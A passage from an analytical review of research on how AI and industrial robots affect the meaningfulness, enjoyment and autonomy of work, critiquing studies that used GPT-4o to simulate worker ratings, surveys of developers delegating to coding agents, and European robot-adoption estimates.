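The sector and occupation terms account for differences between jobs; art directors, for example, may enjoy their work more than payroll clerks do. The estimated gap therefore comes largely from comparing an art director's exposed tasks with her other tasks. The team limited the regression to 3,179 exposed and 2,349 less exposed tasks so that it compared only computer-based work.

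With 33 tests, one or two would normally pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The team corrected for this and called a difference meaningful only if it was also at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale, the gap that would result if one rating in ten moved up by one step. Seven statements met both requirements.

| Statement about the task | Exposed minus less exposed, in points | The same gap in standard deviations |
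|---|---|---|
| Requires new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Makes me feel happy and positive | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Leaves me free to decide how to do it | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Makes me feel supported and socially connected | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Helps me build relationships | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Requires responding to others' emotions | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Benefits from in-person interaction | −0.23 | −0.18 |

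The exposed tasks rated highest for creativity include an art director's first layout for a design and an architect's scale drawings. Those rated highest for freedom include an actuary's construction of probability tables for disasters. These examples are evidence against the old assumption that machines take only routine work. But the differences in ratings between exposed and less exposed tasks are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed task would offer more freedom than a randomly chosen less exposed one about 55 times in 100.

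Of the five value items, only freedom showed a clear gap between exposed tasks and others. The other four were importance, visible outcome, feedback and accomplishment. The relation between exposure and visible outcomes varied noticeably between sectors, so the overall average may hide real differences. Neither the statement that a task feels meaningful and worthwhile nor any of the statements about pointlessness showed a clear gap. The results suggest that exposed tasks are slightly more enjoyable than others, but they don't show that exposed tasks are more meaningful.

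They also don't show that accomplishment is the same in both groups. The 0.1-point rule makes it harder for a statement to qualify if its ratings are bunched together. Ratings of freedom had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.19 standard deviations came to about 0.11 points and barely passed. If ratings of accomplishment had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same relative gap would come to 0.095 points and fail. In standard deviations, the gap for social connection was only about half as large as the gap for freedom, but it passed because those ratings were more spread out.

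Some of the social differences also have a simpler explanation. The team tried to limit the comparison to computer work, but its examples of less exposed tasks include performing oral surgery and, for court bailiffs, giving the public directions. These tasks must be done in person, so they would raise the less exposed group's score for in-person interaction even if AI had no particular trouble with the emotional side of office work.

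### Language models standing in for workers

The regression covers thousands of tasks, but workers rated only 171 of them. The other ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each of 10,131 tasks, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a professional in the relevant occupation, rate every statement and briefly explain each rating. The gaps in the table are therefore differences in how GPT-4o answered when imitating workers. The paper's abstract nevertheless refers to tasks "that workers associate with a sense of agency or happiness".

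Collecting so many ratings makes the estimates look precise, but it can't correct a bias in GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o rates anything involving design as creative and pleasant, adding a thousand more design tasks would only narrow the margin of error around a wrong answer. The exposure index could add to the problem because it uses the same task descriptions that GPT-4o read. Words such as "develop" and "design" might make a description resemble a patent and also lead GPT-4o to rate the task as creative. Exposure would then be related to the creativity ratings even if workers saw no connection.

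Ranjit and colleagues tested the method in several ways. They first measured how consistently raters scored the same tasks, using a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.634 among the workers alone and 0.742 with GPT-4o added, an increase of 0.108. But adding a rater can raise this statistic even if the new ratings contain no information about the tasks. The team therefore shuffled GPT-4o's ratings across tasks before adding them to the workers' ratings. Agreement still rose by 0.079, almost three-quarters of the original increase.

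The real answers improved agreement significantly more than the shuffled ones did, and the researchers conclude from this that GPT-4o's ratings align with workers' ratings. The test does show that the model captured something about individual tasks. But the two increases differ by only 0.029, which is statistically significant but small. This is a weak basis for trusting GPT-4o to detect differences of a tenth of a point.

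They also found that GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from a worker's by 1.10 points, while two workers typically differed by about 1.02 points. This closeness alone doesn't show that GPT-4o can distinguish between tasks, because a rater who gave every task the most typical answer could be even closer to the workers than they were to each other. That is a concern here because Ranjit and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ratings were more uniform and more optimistic than people's. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rated the value of planning and outlining a project at 3.8 for creative writers, while the people surveyed rated it at 2.0.

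The most relevant check drops GPT-4o and uses only the ratings from people. The differences went in the same direction as in the main analysis for six of the seven statements. The exception was creativity, which had the largest gap in the main analysis. The check supports only the direction of the differences, because it used plain averages without adjusting for sector and occupation, and its labels for statistical significance came from GPT-4o's results. If each direction were a coin toss, at least six of seven would match about 6% of the time. The true chance is higher because related statements, such as the four social ones, tend to differ in the same direction.

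Ranjit and colleagues explain the exception by saying that people "tended to underestimate the novelty of tasks", while language models captured finer distinctions. This is hard to accept because GPT-4o was supposed to approximate what workers think, so where the two disagree about how creative a task feels, the workers' answers should count. They also observe that people's ratings varied more between sectors than GPT-4o's did, which doesn't suggest that people missed the distinctions. A better explanation would be that 171 tasks, many of them picked for high exposure, are too few to reveal a difference of this size. In that case, the human data neither confirm nor refute the result on creativity.

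Ranjit and colleagues say that the ratings approximate the range of human answers and that readers should interpret them cautiously. The social differences have the most support, since they appear in both sets of ratings and fit what software can and can't do. The results for happiness and freedom are plausible but slight, and the claim about creativity relies on GPT-4o alone.

The paper also compares the traits that workers want in an AI system with those that 197 developers would build into one. When GPT-4o imitated both groups, the simulated workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while the simulated developers aimed for polite, strict and imaginative ones. The two groups differed most on being polite "even if that means not being fully honest". On the 171 tasks that people also rated, this gap was 1.9 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 1.2 in people's. Politeness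 barely stood out in the human data, where the gaps for all twelve traits ranged from 0.8 to 1.4.

### A survey scale for pointless tasks

Ghia and colleagues used only people's answers, so doubts about GPT-4o do not affect their results. They started from the anthropologist David Graeber's argument in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that many people hold jobs they consider worthless, and that this harms them. Graeber wrote about whole jobs, but workers may find some of their tasks pointless and others valuable. One nurse in the survey saw great purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests, but less in recording patients' details and vital signs.

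To measure pointlessness task by task, the researchers asked how far workers agreed with five statements:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if I stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to my organization's goals.
- I do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or keep up appearances.
- I would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside my field.

Combining the five statements into a single score makes sense only if people answer them in similar ways. Cronbach's alpha, a common test of this, is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It was 0.877 here, which is high. Ghia and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for shared patterns behind the answers, and found a single pattern that accounted for 59.7% of the variation.

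These results show that the five statements are related, but not that they measure only pointlessness. All five express a negative view of the task, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will get a high score. Alpha can also be high if some workers find every task pointless and others find none pointless, so a high alpha doesn't show that the statements distinguish between tasks, as a measure of tasks must.

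Still, the ranking of tasks is believable. Planning fundraising events and conferring with other staff about lessons scored low, while processing loan applications and drafting legal documents scored high. But a high score doesn't mean that workers consider the task worthless. Ranjit and colleagues report an average of 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, almost exactly neutral, for lawyers' drafting and reviewing of documents such as wills and contracts. If that counts as high, much of the variation is between tasks that workers firmly deny are pointless and tasks they are unsure about.

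When GPT-4o rated tasks in place of workers, it gave legal drafting a pointlessness score of 0.00, on the grounds that the work is essential and affects clients' rights. Lawyers can know this and still find parts of the work bureaucratic. Across sectors, GPT-4o's scores largely failed to reflect differences in pointlessness that people reported.

### Pointlessness and the wish to delegate

Ghia and colleagues found that when a worker's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, automation desire was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.48, so the link is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it is moderate in size. In WORKBank, workers' ratings of automation desire for the same task typically differed from the task's average by about 1.1 points. If answers in Ghia and colleagues' survey were similarly spread, pointlessness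 would account for roughly an eighth of the variation in desire.

The same increase in pointlessness was associated with a 0.216-point decrease in required human involvement on the Human Agency Scale. Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that pointless tasks are feasible to automate, though they acknowledge that they measured only what workers think is feasible. But an employee who believes that nobody reads a report may say it needs little human involvement because they see no need to check it, even if AI would fill it with mistakes.

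A task can also matter greatly to others while feeling pointless to the person who does it. A nurse may find it tedious to record vital signs, but a doctor may rely on those figures to choose a treatment. For this reason, Ghia and colleagues don't recommend abolishing the tasks that score high for pointlessness. They suggest that reliable AI could handle such tasks while workers spend more time on those they find meaningful, though their survey did not test this.

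The workers also wanted a different kind of AI for these tasks, favoring speed and simplicity over explanations and flexibility, apparently because they mainly wanted to get the task done. Yet Ghia and colleagues report that workers still valued politeness and empathy. This conflicts somewhat with the claim that workers want AI to be blunt, and suggests that the preference depends on the task.

### Could a worker's general mood explain the link?

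Each worker rated both pointlessness and desire for automation in the same survey, so something about the worker may have influenced both answers. For example, two loan officers might rate the same three tasks. One is fed up with her job, finds all three fairly pointless and would hand them all to AI. The other likes her job, finds none of them pointless and wants to keep them all. Pointlessness and desire for automation would correlate perfectly across the six ratings, even though neither officer said she would rather give up one task than another.

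The published model does not clearly rule this out. Ghia and colleagues write that it includes task and occupation as fixed effects. Adjusting for the task removes whatever makes it more or less pointless on average, so the estimate comes from comparing people who rated the same task. Those people could still differ in their general feelings about work or AI, among other things. The researchers call it a mixed-effects model. Such models often include a term for each person, which would have removed some of the influence of mood, but the researchers don't mention one.

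A habit of picking high numbers can't explain all the results. People with that habit would score high on pointlessness and automation desire, but they would also choose a high level of human involvement. In the survey, higher scores on the first two went with less human involvement. A bad mood fits the results better, because someone who wants to get rid of their work may also say that AI could do it without them.

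Other evidence suggests that mood is not the only cause. The nurse distinguished between two of her own tasks, which a general mood would not lead her to do. In WORKBank, the tasks workers enjoyed less also tended to be the ones they would rather hand over. Shao and colleagues compared averages over several workers, which cancels out part of the effect of individual moods. Pointlessness itself therefore probably matters, but these findings can't show how much of the 0.39 points it explains.

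A researcher could run a better test on the existing data by subtracting each worker's average rating from her individual ratings, then checking whether she wants to hand over the tasks she finds more pointless than her others. This would rule out the worker's general mood as an explanation, but the result would be imprecise because there are only about three tasks per worker. A new survey with ten tasks per person would be much more precise.

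If workers in an occupation mostly agree on which tasks are pointless, an employer can automate those tasks for everyone. But if the link comes mainly from differences in how workers see the same task, as the model's description implies, it would be wiser to let each worker decide what to delegate.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The warning that AI reaches enjoyable tasks is compatible with the finding that workers want to give away pointless ones, because AI's ability to do a task doesn't depend on whether workers want to keep it. For example, AI can both sketch a graphic designer's first layout and convert her files for the printer. She may be delighted to lose the conversion but sorry to lose the sketch, which may be her favorite part of the job. Similarly, in WORKBank, desktop publishers were keen to hand over file conversion, while graphic designers mostly wanted to keep creating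 layouts.

In this example, Ranjit and colleagues would compare the client conversation with the sketch and the conversion. They would find that the tasks AI can do involve more creativity and less human contact. Ghia and colleagues would compare how pointless each task seems with how much the designer wants AI to do it, whether or not AI can.

Exposed and less exposed tasks don't clearly differ in how pointless they are, which also fits this reading. AI seems to reach pointless and worthwhile tasks alike, so a task's exposure is a poor guide to whether workers would welcome its automation. This is only weak evidence, however, because the ratings came from GPT-4o, which rated few tasks as pointless. The two papers therefore don't establish what share of exposed tasks workers would be glad to lose.

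Each of the 171 tasks has an exposure score and ratings of automation desire from several workers, so researchers could help settle this by checking whether workers are more or less willing to hand over the exposed tasks. Neither paper reports this comparison, but Ranjit and colleagues have made the human ratings public. The closest available result is from WORKBank, where desire for automation was only weakly related to experts' judgments of what AI could do.

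Workers' wishes may have little influence on which tasks are automated. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, vendors and technical teams usually make that choice, often under pressure to raise efficiency. If they choose tasks by what AI can do, they will remove some drudgery and some of the best parts of people's jobs. The paper proposes giving workers a say in which groups of tasks are considered for automation. It also suggests software that lets workers reserve a stage of a task for themselves, or that waits for their rough ideas before offering a draft.

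Ranjit and colleagues did not test whether these measures protect enjoyment or autonomy. Their warning of "mass demoralization" goes beyond their data, because they asked workers how tasks feel and did not follow them as AI took over those tasks. An art director may have more freedom if AI generates ten layouts for her to develop, or less if her manager expects her to tidy up its output.

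## What software developers and other professionals who use AI keep for themselves

WORKBank asked people to suppose that AI could do a task completely. For many software developers, this is no longer hypothetical. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of developers use AI agents, almost double the share in the programming website's previous annual survey. Developers' choices about what to keep for themselves therefore reflect some experience of handing work to AI.

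### Four ratings of each task at Microsoft

For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and kept 860 usable responses, all from people who had used AI tools. The survey covered 20 tasks, grouped into areas of work such as quality control and operations. Each developer chose two or three areas and rated the tasks in them.

Participants rated four features of each task from 1 to 5, then said how open they were to AI support and how often they used AI for the task. The table's last two columns show how many standard deviations openness and use changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, with the other features and the developer's experience held constant.

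| Feature | What it measures | Openness to AI support | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | How much the task matters to the project, other people or one's own goals | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | How well the task fits one's interests, expertise and professional self-image | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | How responsible one feels for the outcome | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | How much mental effort the task takes | +0.12 | +0.09 |

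Professional identity, which is different from task identity in the job characteristics model, was the only feature associated with less openness to AI. Developers were more open to AI support on tasks they considered important, probably because support can leave them in charge. For example, a developer may want AI to look for flaws in a critical program but not to write it.

Identity has little effect. Choudhuri and colleagues call the effect medium, but they use cut-offs normally applied to a different statistic. By the usual cut-offs for the statistic they report, it is below the threshold for a small effect. Developers also used AI more on the tasks they identified with. The researchers think developers did this to refine their craft, but developers may also spend more time on these tasks and so have more occasions to use AI.

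### Which tasks developers wanted help with

The next table shows what share of developers agreed that each task was part of their professional identity, and whether they wanted more or less AI support for it than for the average task.

| Task | Part of professional identity | Wish for AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 97% | Above average |
| System design | 91% | Below average |
| Building AI features into products | 75% | Below average |
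| Mentoring and onboarding | 70% | Below average |
| Testing | 59% | Above average |
| Customer support | 41% | Below average |
| Communicating with stakeholders | 35% | Below average |
| Documentation | 31% | Above average |

Professional identity alone can't explain this division. Developers identified with coding more than with any other task, yet they wanted AI's help with it. They mostly wanted to keep AI out of stakeholder communication, though few identified with that task.

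Their written answers explain some of this. Developers like some parts of coding and find others tedious. Several wanted AI to write test cases and boilerplate, the routine code that is much the same each time. "Leave me to do the fun [parts]," one wrote. Another didn't want AI to write code at all because that was the part they enjoyed. Developers thought that trust with clients and new colleagues depended on personal contact, and one pointed out that mentors also learn from mentoring.

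Developers had a different reason for keeping system design. Many doubted that AI knew enough about the product and its history to make good decisions, though better AI could remove that objection.

### Doing the work and making the decisions

The survey also asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, analyzed the answers of the 448 developers who had written enough to classify. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers by the most independence that each would allow AI:

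- **Level 1:** AI has no part in the task.
- **Level 2:** AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
- **Level 3:** AI does the work, but it takes effect only if the developer approves.
- **Level 4:** AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
- **Level 5:** AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Two researchers rechecked a sample and agreed closely with the models. The highest level developers accepted was 3 or lower in 74% of the answers, 4 in 10% and 5 in 16%. The typical limit was level 3 for development, testing and operations. It was level 2 for design and planning, and for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication.

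Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do the work rather than just make suggestions. The odds that they would were 18% lower with each standard deviation increase in accountability. As one developer said of reviewing code, "marking my approval puts my name on it." In the earlier analysis, developers who felt more accountable were slightly more open to AI support. Both results make sense if people who will be blamed for mistakes want AI to check their work but prefer to do it themselves.

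Professional identity had a clearer effect at the next step, where AI acts without needing approval. A one standard deviation increase in identity lowered the odds that developers would accept this by 22%. For example, if 26% of developers would normally accept it, about 22% of those with the stronger identity would. Heavy work demands raised the odds. One developer who loved coding would still hand it over because there was "simply too much work to do".

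The researchers conclude that accountability determines who does the work and identity determines who decides. The data support this only weakly, because the estimated effects of identity at the two steps have widely overlapping margins of error, as do those of accountability. Each factor may matter about equally at both steps.

Individual differences were much larger than any of these effects. The four ratings, the developer's experience and attitudes, and the kind of work together explained 7% of the variation in how much independence developers would allow AI. Other lasting differences between developers explained another 42%. As in WORKBank, two people in the same job may want very different things from AI.

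### What workers, creatives and scientists told an AI interviewer

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025), Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview a wider range of professionals about their use of AI. Claude interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic recruited them through websites for paid online tasks, so they were not necessarily Claude users. But they knew that an AI system was interviewing them, which may have made some of them more polite about AI.

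In a later round, held over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to the company's *What 81,000 people*. This sample leaves out most people who tried Claude and gave up on it, but not all of the users interviewed were content. For example, a lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

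In the first round, general workers wanted to delegate routine work and keep the tasks that defined them professionally. A pastor hoped AI would take over administration and leave more time for people, and an educator always wrote their own lesson plans. Anthropic gives no percentage for this pattern. The closest figure is that 55% of general workers were anxious about AI's effect on their future, and a quarter of those (about 14% of all general workers) limited their use of it.

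All 125 creatives wanted to stay in control of their work, much as arts workers in WORKBank had little desire for automation. But many admitted that they didn't always manage it. One artist estimated that the concepts were "60% AI, 40% my ideas". The creatives may have accepted losing some control because AI saved them time, as 97% said it did.

Scientists used AI mainly for reviewing literature, writing and coding, but chose hypotheses and designed experiments themselves. The main obstacle to delegating more, in 79% of the interviews, was that they didn't trust AI's output. Most were not keeping this work out of attachment to it, as 91% wanted more help from AI and many hoped it would come up with new scientific ideas. AI has become much better at research since 2025, so scientists may already be delegating work they kept then.

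Anthropic also compared what people said with records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the recorded conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation. The interviews and the records covered different people, and the interview figures are shares of people, while the conversation figures are shares of tasks. Someone who mostly works alongside AI may still give it many small jobs to do alone, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people exaggerate their own part in the work.

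The recorded share depends on definitions too. Shao, Zhao and colleagues classified only 18.2% of Claude.ai conversations from spring 2026 as ones in which AI worked alone or nearly alone. People's habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, so most of the gap probably reflects how the researchers defined automation. Records of use are therefore not a neutral standard for judging whether workers describe their habits accurately.

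### How expectations differ between occupations

The value of keeping a task can also depend on how others see people who use AI. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of general workers mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) found in *AI in the Workplace* that this concern varies between occupations. They interviewed eight IT workers, eight doctors, and eight restaurant and bar workers about their jobs, then asked them to imagine working with an AI system of their choice.

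The interviews covered job decency (basic conditions such as hours, pay and security) and meaningfulness (which includes accomplishment, relationships and pride). The IT workers and doctors expected better hours but a worse social image, because they thought the public would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work. The restaurant and bar workers expected no improvement in their hours but thought that working with AI would raise their standing. This difference may arise because people respect doctors and programmers for expertise that AI now seems to have, while few associate waiting tables with advanced technology.

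With only 24 people, the study can suggest such differences but not measure them. The groups also differed in ways other than occupation. Seven of the eight restaurant and bar workers lived in Europe, while six of the eight doctors lived in Asia. All the IT workers used AI in their jobs, but only two of the restaurant and bar workers had even tried ChatGPT. The interviews took place in early 2024, so most participants were predicting how AI would affect their work, whereas many developers can now report the effects from experience.

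### When agents write the code

Developers who let agents write most of their code might lose the part of the job they enjoyed, or come to take pride in design and review instead. In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before (*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 2026). Of the 331 developers whose answers they analyzed, about 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents or setting standards for the agents' output. One said that AI wrote more than 90% of the team's code and that the developers acted as "a protective layer". Another reported now spending time on architecture and judgment.

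These answers show that some developers are shifting to different tasks, but not whether they find those tasks as rewarding as the old ones. The question also covered only gains. The paper warns that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge and find less meaning in it. That is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not ask participants to rate how meaningful their work was.

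Brian Houck's *The AI-native developer* summarizes a study that included interviews with 22 skilled users of AI. Those who ran several agents at once expected AI to write 90% to 100% of code within two years, and the prospect energized them. But mid-career developers wondered whether they were getting better at engineering or "just better at prompting". One practitioner quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) said that AI was "undermining the enjoyment of programming".

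*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, about half of whom used agents every day. Agents made coding more enjoyable for 72% of respondents. Roughly a third of them, or about a quarter of all respondents, also agreed that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. A developer might have more fun because features appear within minutes, but be less satisfied because she did little to produce them. Experiments that give people an active or a passive role can test this explanation more directly.

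Reviewing code did not seem to be an easy replacement for writing it. Agents reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to report a greater loss of satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34). The correlation doesn't prove that monitoring caused the loss, since people who dislike agents may find everything about them more tiring.

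Many also deliberately kept some work for themselves. When asked why they sometimes worked without an agent, 51% said they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. The survey included only people who still used agents. The 72% might have been lower if it had also counted developers who had stopped using them, perhaps because they missed writing code.

Design may also be a less reliable source of accomplishment for developers who use AI. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 aspects of programming from 1 to 5, once for working with AI and once for working without it. Control over design and architecture averaged 4.54 without AI and 3.38 with it. Ratings for entering deep focus fell from 4.25 to 3.02. Respondents also reported losing track more often of what their code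 was supposed to do when they used AI. If AI were mainly removing drudgery, they would be expected to report fewer pointless tasks, but they did not.

Yet respondents said they wrote large blocks of original code about as often with AI as without it. Either agents were not writing most of their code, or some counted the agents' code as their own. The survey is therefore better evidence about AI assistance in general than about developers who have stopped writing code.

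The reported losses came mainly from experienced programmers. Across all 26 items, with negative ones reverse-scored, those with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it. Among the 14 people with less experience, the gap was 0.10 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Experienced programmers may have lost more, or they may remember programming without AI too fondly. Most of the newer programmers had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison. As more people like them enter the profession, surveys could record less regret even if the work becomes no more satisfying.

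## Robots and automation in European industry and in a nine-country survey

Industrial robots have been in factories for decades, so researchers can study their long-term effects on work, which they can't yet do for coding agents. Nikolova and colleagues compared industries in 20 European countries that bought many robots with those that bought few, and concluded that robots make work slightly less meaningful and give workers less say in how they do it. But when a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked workers in nine countries about automation, more of them thought it increased their autonomy than thought it reduced it.

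### Linking workers' answers to robots

The European answers come from the 2010, 2015 and 2021 rounds of the European Working Conditions Survey. About 26,000 workers from 14 industries answered the questions on meaning. The industries include car making, food, farming, construction and education, but not most services. Nikolova and colleagues combined the answers into four indexes, three of which correspond to the needs in self-determination theory.

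| Index | What the survey asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work meaningfulness | Whether the job gives a feeling of work well done and of doing useful work | Five steps from "never" to "always" |
| Autonomy | Whether the worker can choose or change the order of tasks, the methods and the speed | Yes or no |
| Competence | Whether the worker has the right skills, solves unforeseen problems and learns new things | Yes or no for skills, "never" to "always" for the rest |
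| Relatedness | Whether colleagues and the manager help and support the worker | Five steps from "never" to "always" |

The competence questions have low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha is 0.42), and the 2021 round left them out. The results for competence and relatedness also weakened in some robustness checks, so the results for meaning and autonomy deserve most of the attention.

None of these questions mentions robots. The team took the number of robots in each industry and country from the International Federation of Robotics and calculated how many each industry had added per 10,000 workers over four years. For example, a packer in a Spanish food factory who answered in 2021 was matched with the robots that the whole Spanish food industry added between 2016 and 2020. Her own factory may not have had any. Each round also had different respondents, so the study can't show how anyone's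 feelings changed when robots arrived.

### Why the study needs an instrumental variable

Simply comparing industries could give the wrong answer. If Italian food producers lost orders, for example, they might cut staff and buy robots to save money. The remaining workers might feel less useful because of the slump, but the data would show only that robot use rose and meaning fell. Workers also choose where to work, and people who don't mind a fixed pace may be more willing to take jobs in highly automated plants.

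Economists often deal with such problems by using an instrumental variable, which influences the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Nikolova and colleagues used the number of robots that the same industry added in the other countries. Italian food producers buy robots partly because packing robots have improved, which also leads French and Polish producers to buy them. A slump confined to Italy does not affect how many robots the French and Polish producers buy.

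The researchers first predict how many robots Italian food producers would add, based on what food producers elsewhere did. They then relate Italian workers' answers to this prediction instead of the actual number, which removes the influence of purely Italian events. Adoption abroad predicted adoption at home very well. With this method, the estimated harm was nearly twice as large for meaning and almost three times as large for autonomy as in the simple comparison.

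The method fails if something else affects the same industry in many countries and also changes how its workers feel. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for this directly. Offshoring is one possibility, since manufacturers in several countries may have bought robots while moving other work abroad. When they added a measure of how easily each industry's jobs could move abroad in the working paper, the estimated effects on meaning and autonomy shrank by about a third but remained clearly negative. Other unmeasured shared influences could account for more of the effect.

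Lasting differences between industries are a bigger concern. The main analysis adjusts for country, survey year, broad occupation and personal traits, but not for industry. Car makers add many robots in every country. If assembling cars has always felt less meaningful than teaching, perhaps because of the noise or the pace of the line, that difference could look like an effect of robots. Using adoption abroad doesn't solve this problem, because car plants differ from schools in other countries too. Comparing each industry with its own past would remove such differences. But the team notes that the indexes changed only modestly within industries, so that comparison might be too imprecise to detect a small effect.

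The working paper also says that the instrument doesn't solve the problem of workers choosing their industry, while the published article says it does. The working paper is more convincing, because if people who value freedom avoid car plants everywhere, adoption abroad will also predict what kind of person works in a car plant. The researchers found that people in their first year at a company were affected about as much as longer-serving colleagues. This makes it less likely that the results come from unhappy workers gradually leaving, but it doesn't rule out differences in who applied for the jobs.

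### How 0.9% became 6.8%

Nikolova and colleagues report that doubling robotization lowers meaningfulness by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. They also predict that meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5% if the food industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, with 629, which they call a 7.5-fold increase. These two predictions don't follow from the formula the study uses.

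The study doesn't enter the number of added robots, *x*, into the analysis directly. It uses the inverse hyperbolic sine:

**IHS(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))**

For anything more than a few robots, this transformation behaves like a logarithm, but it also works for zero and negative numbers. Doubling the number of added robots therefore lowers meaningfulness by about the same amount, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200.

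The meaningfulness index averages 50 and falls by 0.447 points for each one-unit rise in IHS. Dividing 0.447 by 50 gives about 0.009, so a 1% increase in robots lowers meaningfulness by about 0.009%. The researchers multiplied this figure by 100 to get the effect of a doubling, and by 750 for the food industry, which gives 6.8%. But this multiplication is accurate only for small changes, because each additional robot has less effect than the one before.

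The formula gives much smaller numbers. A doubling raises IHS by about 0.69, so meaningfulness falls by 0.69 × 0.447 = 0.31 points, or 0.6%. Going from 74 robots to 629 is a 750% increase, to 8.5 times as many, or about 3.1 doublings. This raises IHS by 2.14, so meaningfulness falls by 0.96 points, or 1.9%.

| Increase in robots | Meaningfulness, as published | Meaningfulness, from the formula | Autonomy, as published | Autonomy, from the formula |
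|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | −0.9% | −0.6% | −1.0% | −0.7% |
| From 74 to 629 per 10,000 workers | −6.8% | −1.9% | −7.5% | −2.2% |

The formula applies to robots added over four years, not to the total number in use, but this makes almost no difference to the example. Between 2016 and 2020, the food industry added about 20 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry about 171, again roughly 8.6 times as many.

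Multiplying the percentage increase in robots by 0.009 can give badly wrong estimates, as it does for mining. The number of robots in mining rose by 2,601% between 2005 and 2020, from almost none, which would imply a 23% loss of meaning. That is more than a full standard deviation and hard to reconcile with the modest changes the team observed within industries.

The percentages are also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers set the average of each index at 50. If they had chosen 100 and kept the same spread, every percentage would be half as large. Standard deviations avoid this problem. A doubling of robots lowers meaningfulness by 0.03 standard deviations, and going from the food industry's level of robots to the car industry's lowers it by about 0.10, which is close to the effect of AI monitoring in Nikolova's Dutch experiment. The published 6.8% would be 0.34 standard deviations.

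In *Robots make your work less meaningful*, a Brookings summary for general readers, the researchers call the 6.8% figure "staggering". But workers who thought they might lose their job within six months scored 2.6 points lower on meaningfulness, more than eight times the drop associated with a doubling of robots.

### Who loses autonomy

Robots can affect people in the same workplace differently. Nikolova and colleagues describe a case study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists had more time to advise patients and found their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to find and fetch the medicines, now mostly loaded them into the robot, following its instructions about where to put them. The technicians gained status because only they were allowed to repair the robot, which often broke down.

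The European data show a similar division for autonomy. The next table gives the working paper's estimates as the effect of doubling robots, on a scale where ten points equal one standard deviation.

| Workers | Change in autonomy, in points | Change in meaningfulness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Make repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Don't make such movements | −0.08 | −0.27 |
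| Work with computers | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| Don't work with computers | −0.90 | −0.32 |
| Deal with customers, patients or other outsiders | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Don't deal with outsiders | −0.32 | −0.18 |

In these estimates, nearly all the loss of autonomy occurs among people with repetitive tasks. For everyone else, the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The published article makes a slightly weaker claim, that the harm is greater for people with repetitive tasks.

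Working with computers cancels out the loss of autonomy that comes with robots. The researchers interpret this as a sign that computer users control the machines. That may be true of a technician who programs a welding robot but not of a payroll clerk, and the survey counts both as computer users. Computer users may therefore keep their autonomy because robots don't affect office work, rather than because controlling a machine protects it.

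The loss of meaning varies much less. It is similar whether or not people do repetitive work, and whether or not they use a computer. The main exception is that people who deal with outsiders seem to lose about twice as much meaning as those who don't, although the researchers had expected social tasks to protect workers.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest that the loss of meaning is so even across workers because people find meaning in the goals of their work more than in particular tasks. But we would also expect an even loss if robot-heavy industries had always offered less meaningful work for other reasons. If robots reduced meaning by taking over tasks, the assistants in the pharmacy should lose more of it than the pharmacists. The evidence that robots reduce autonomy is more convincing than the evidence that they reduce meaning, because the loss of autonomy is concentrated among the workers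 whose tasks robots are most likely to change.

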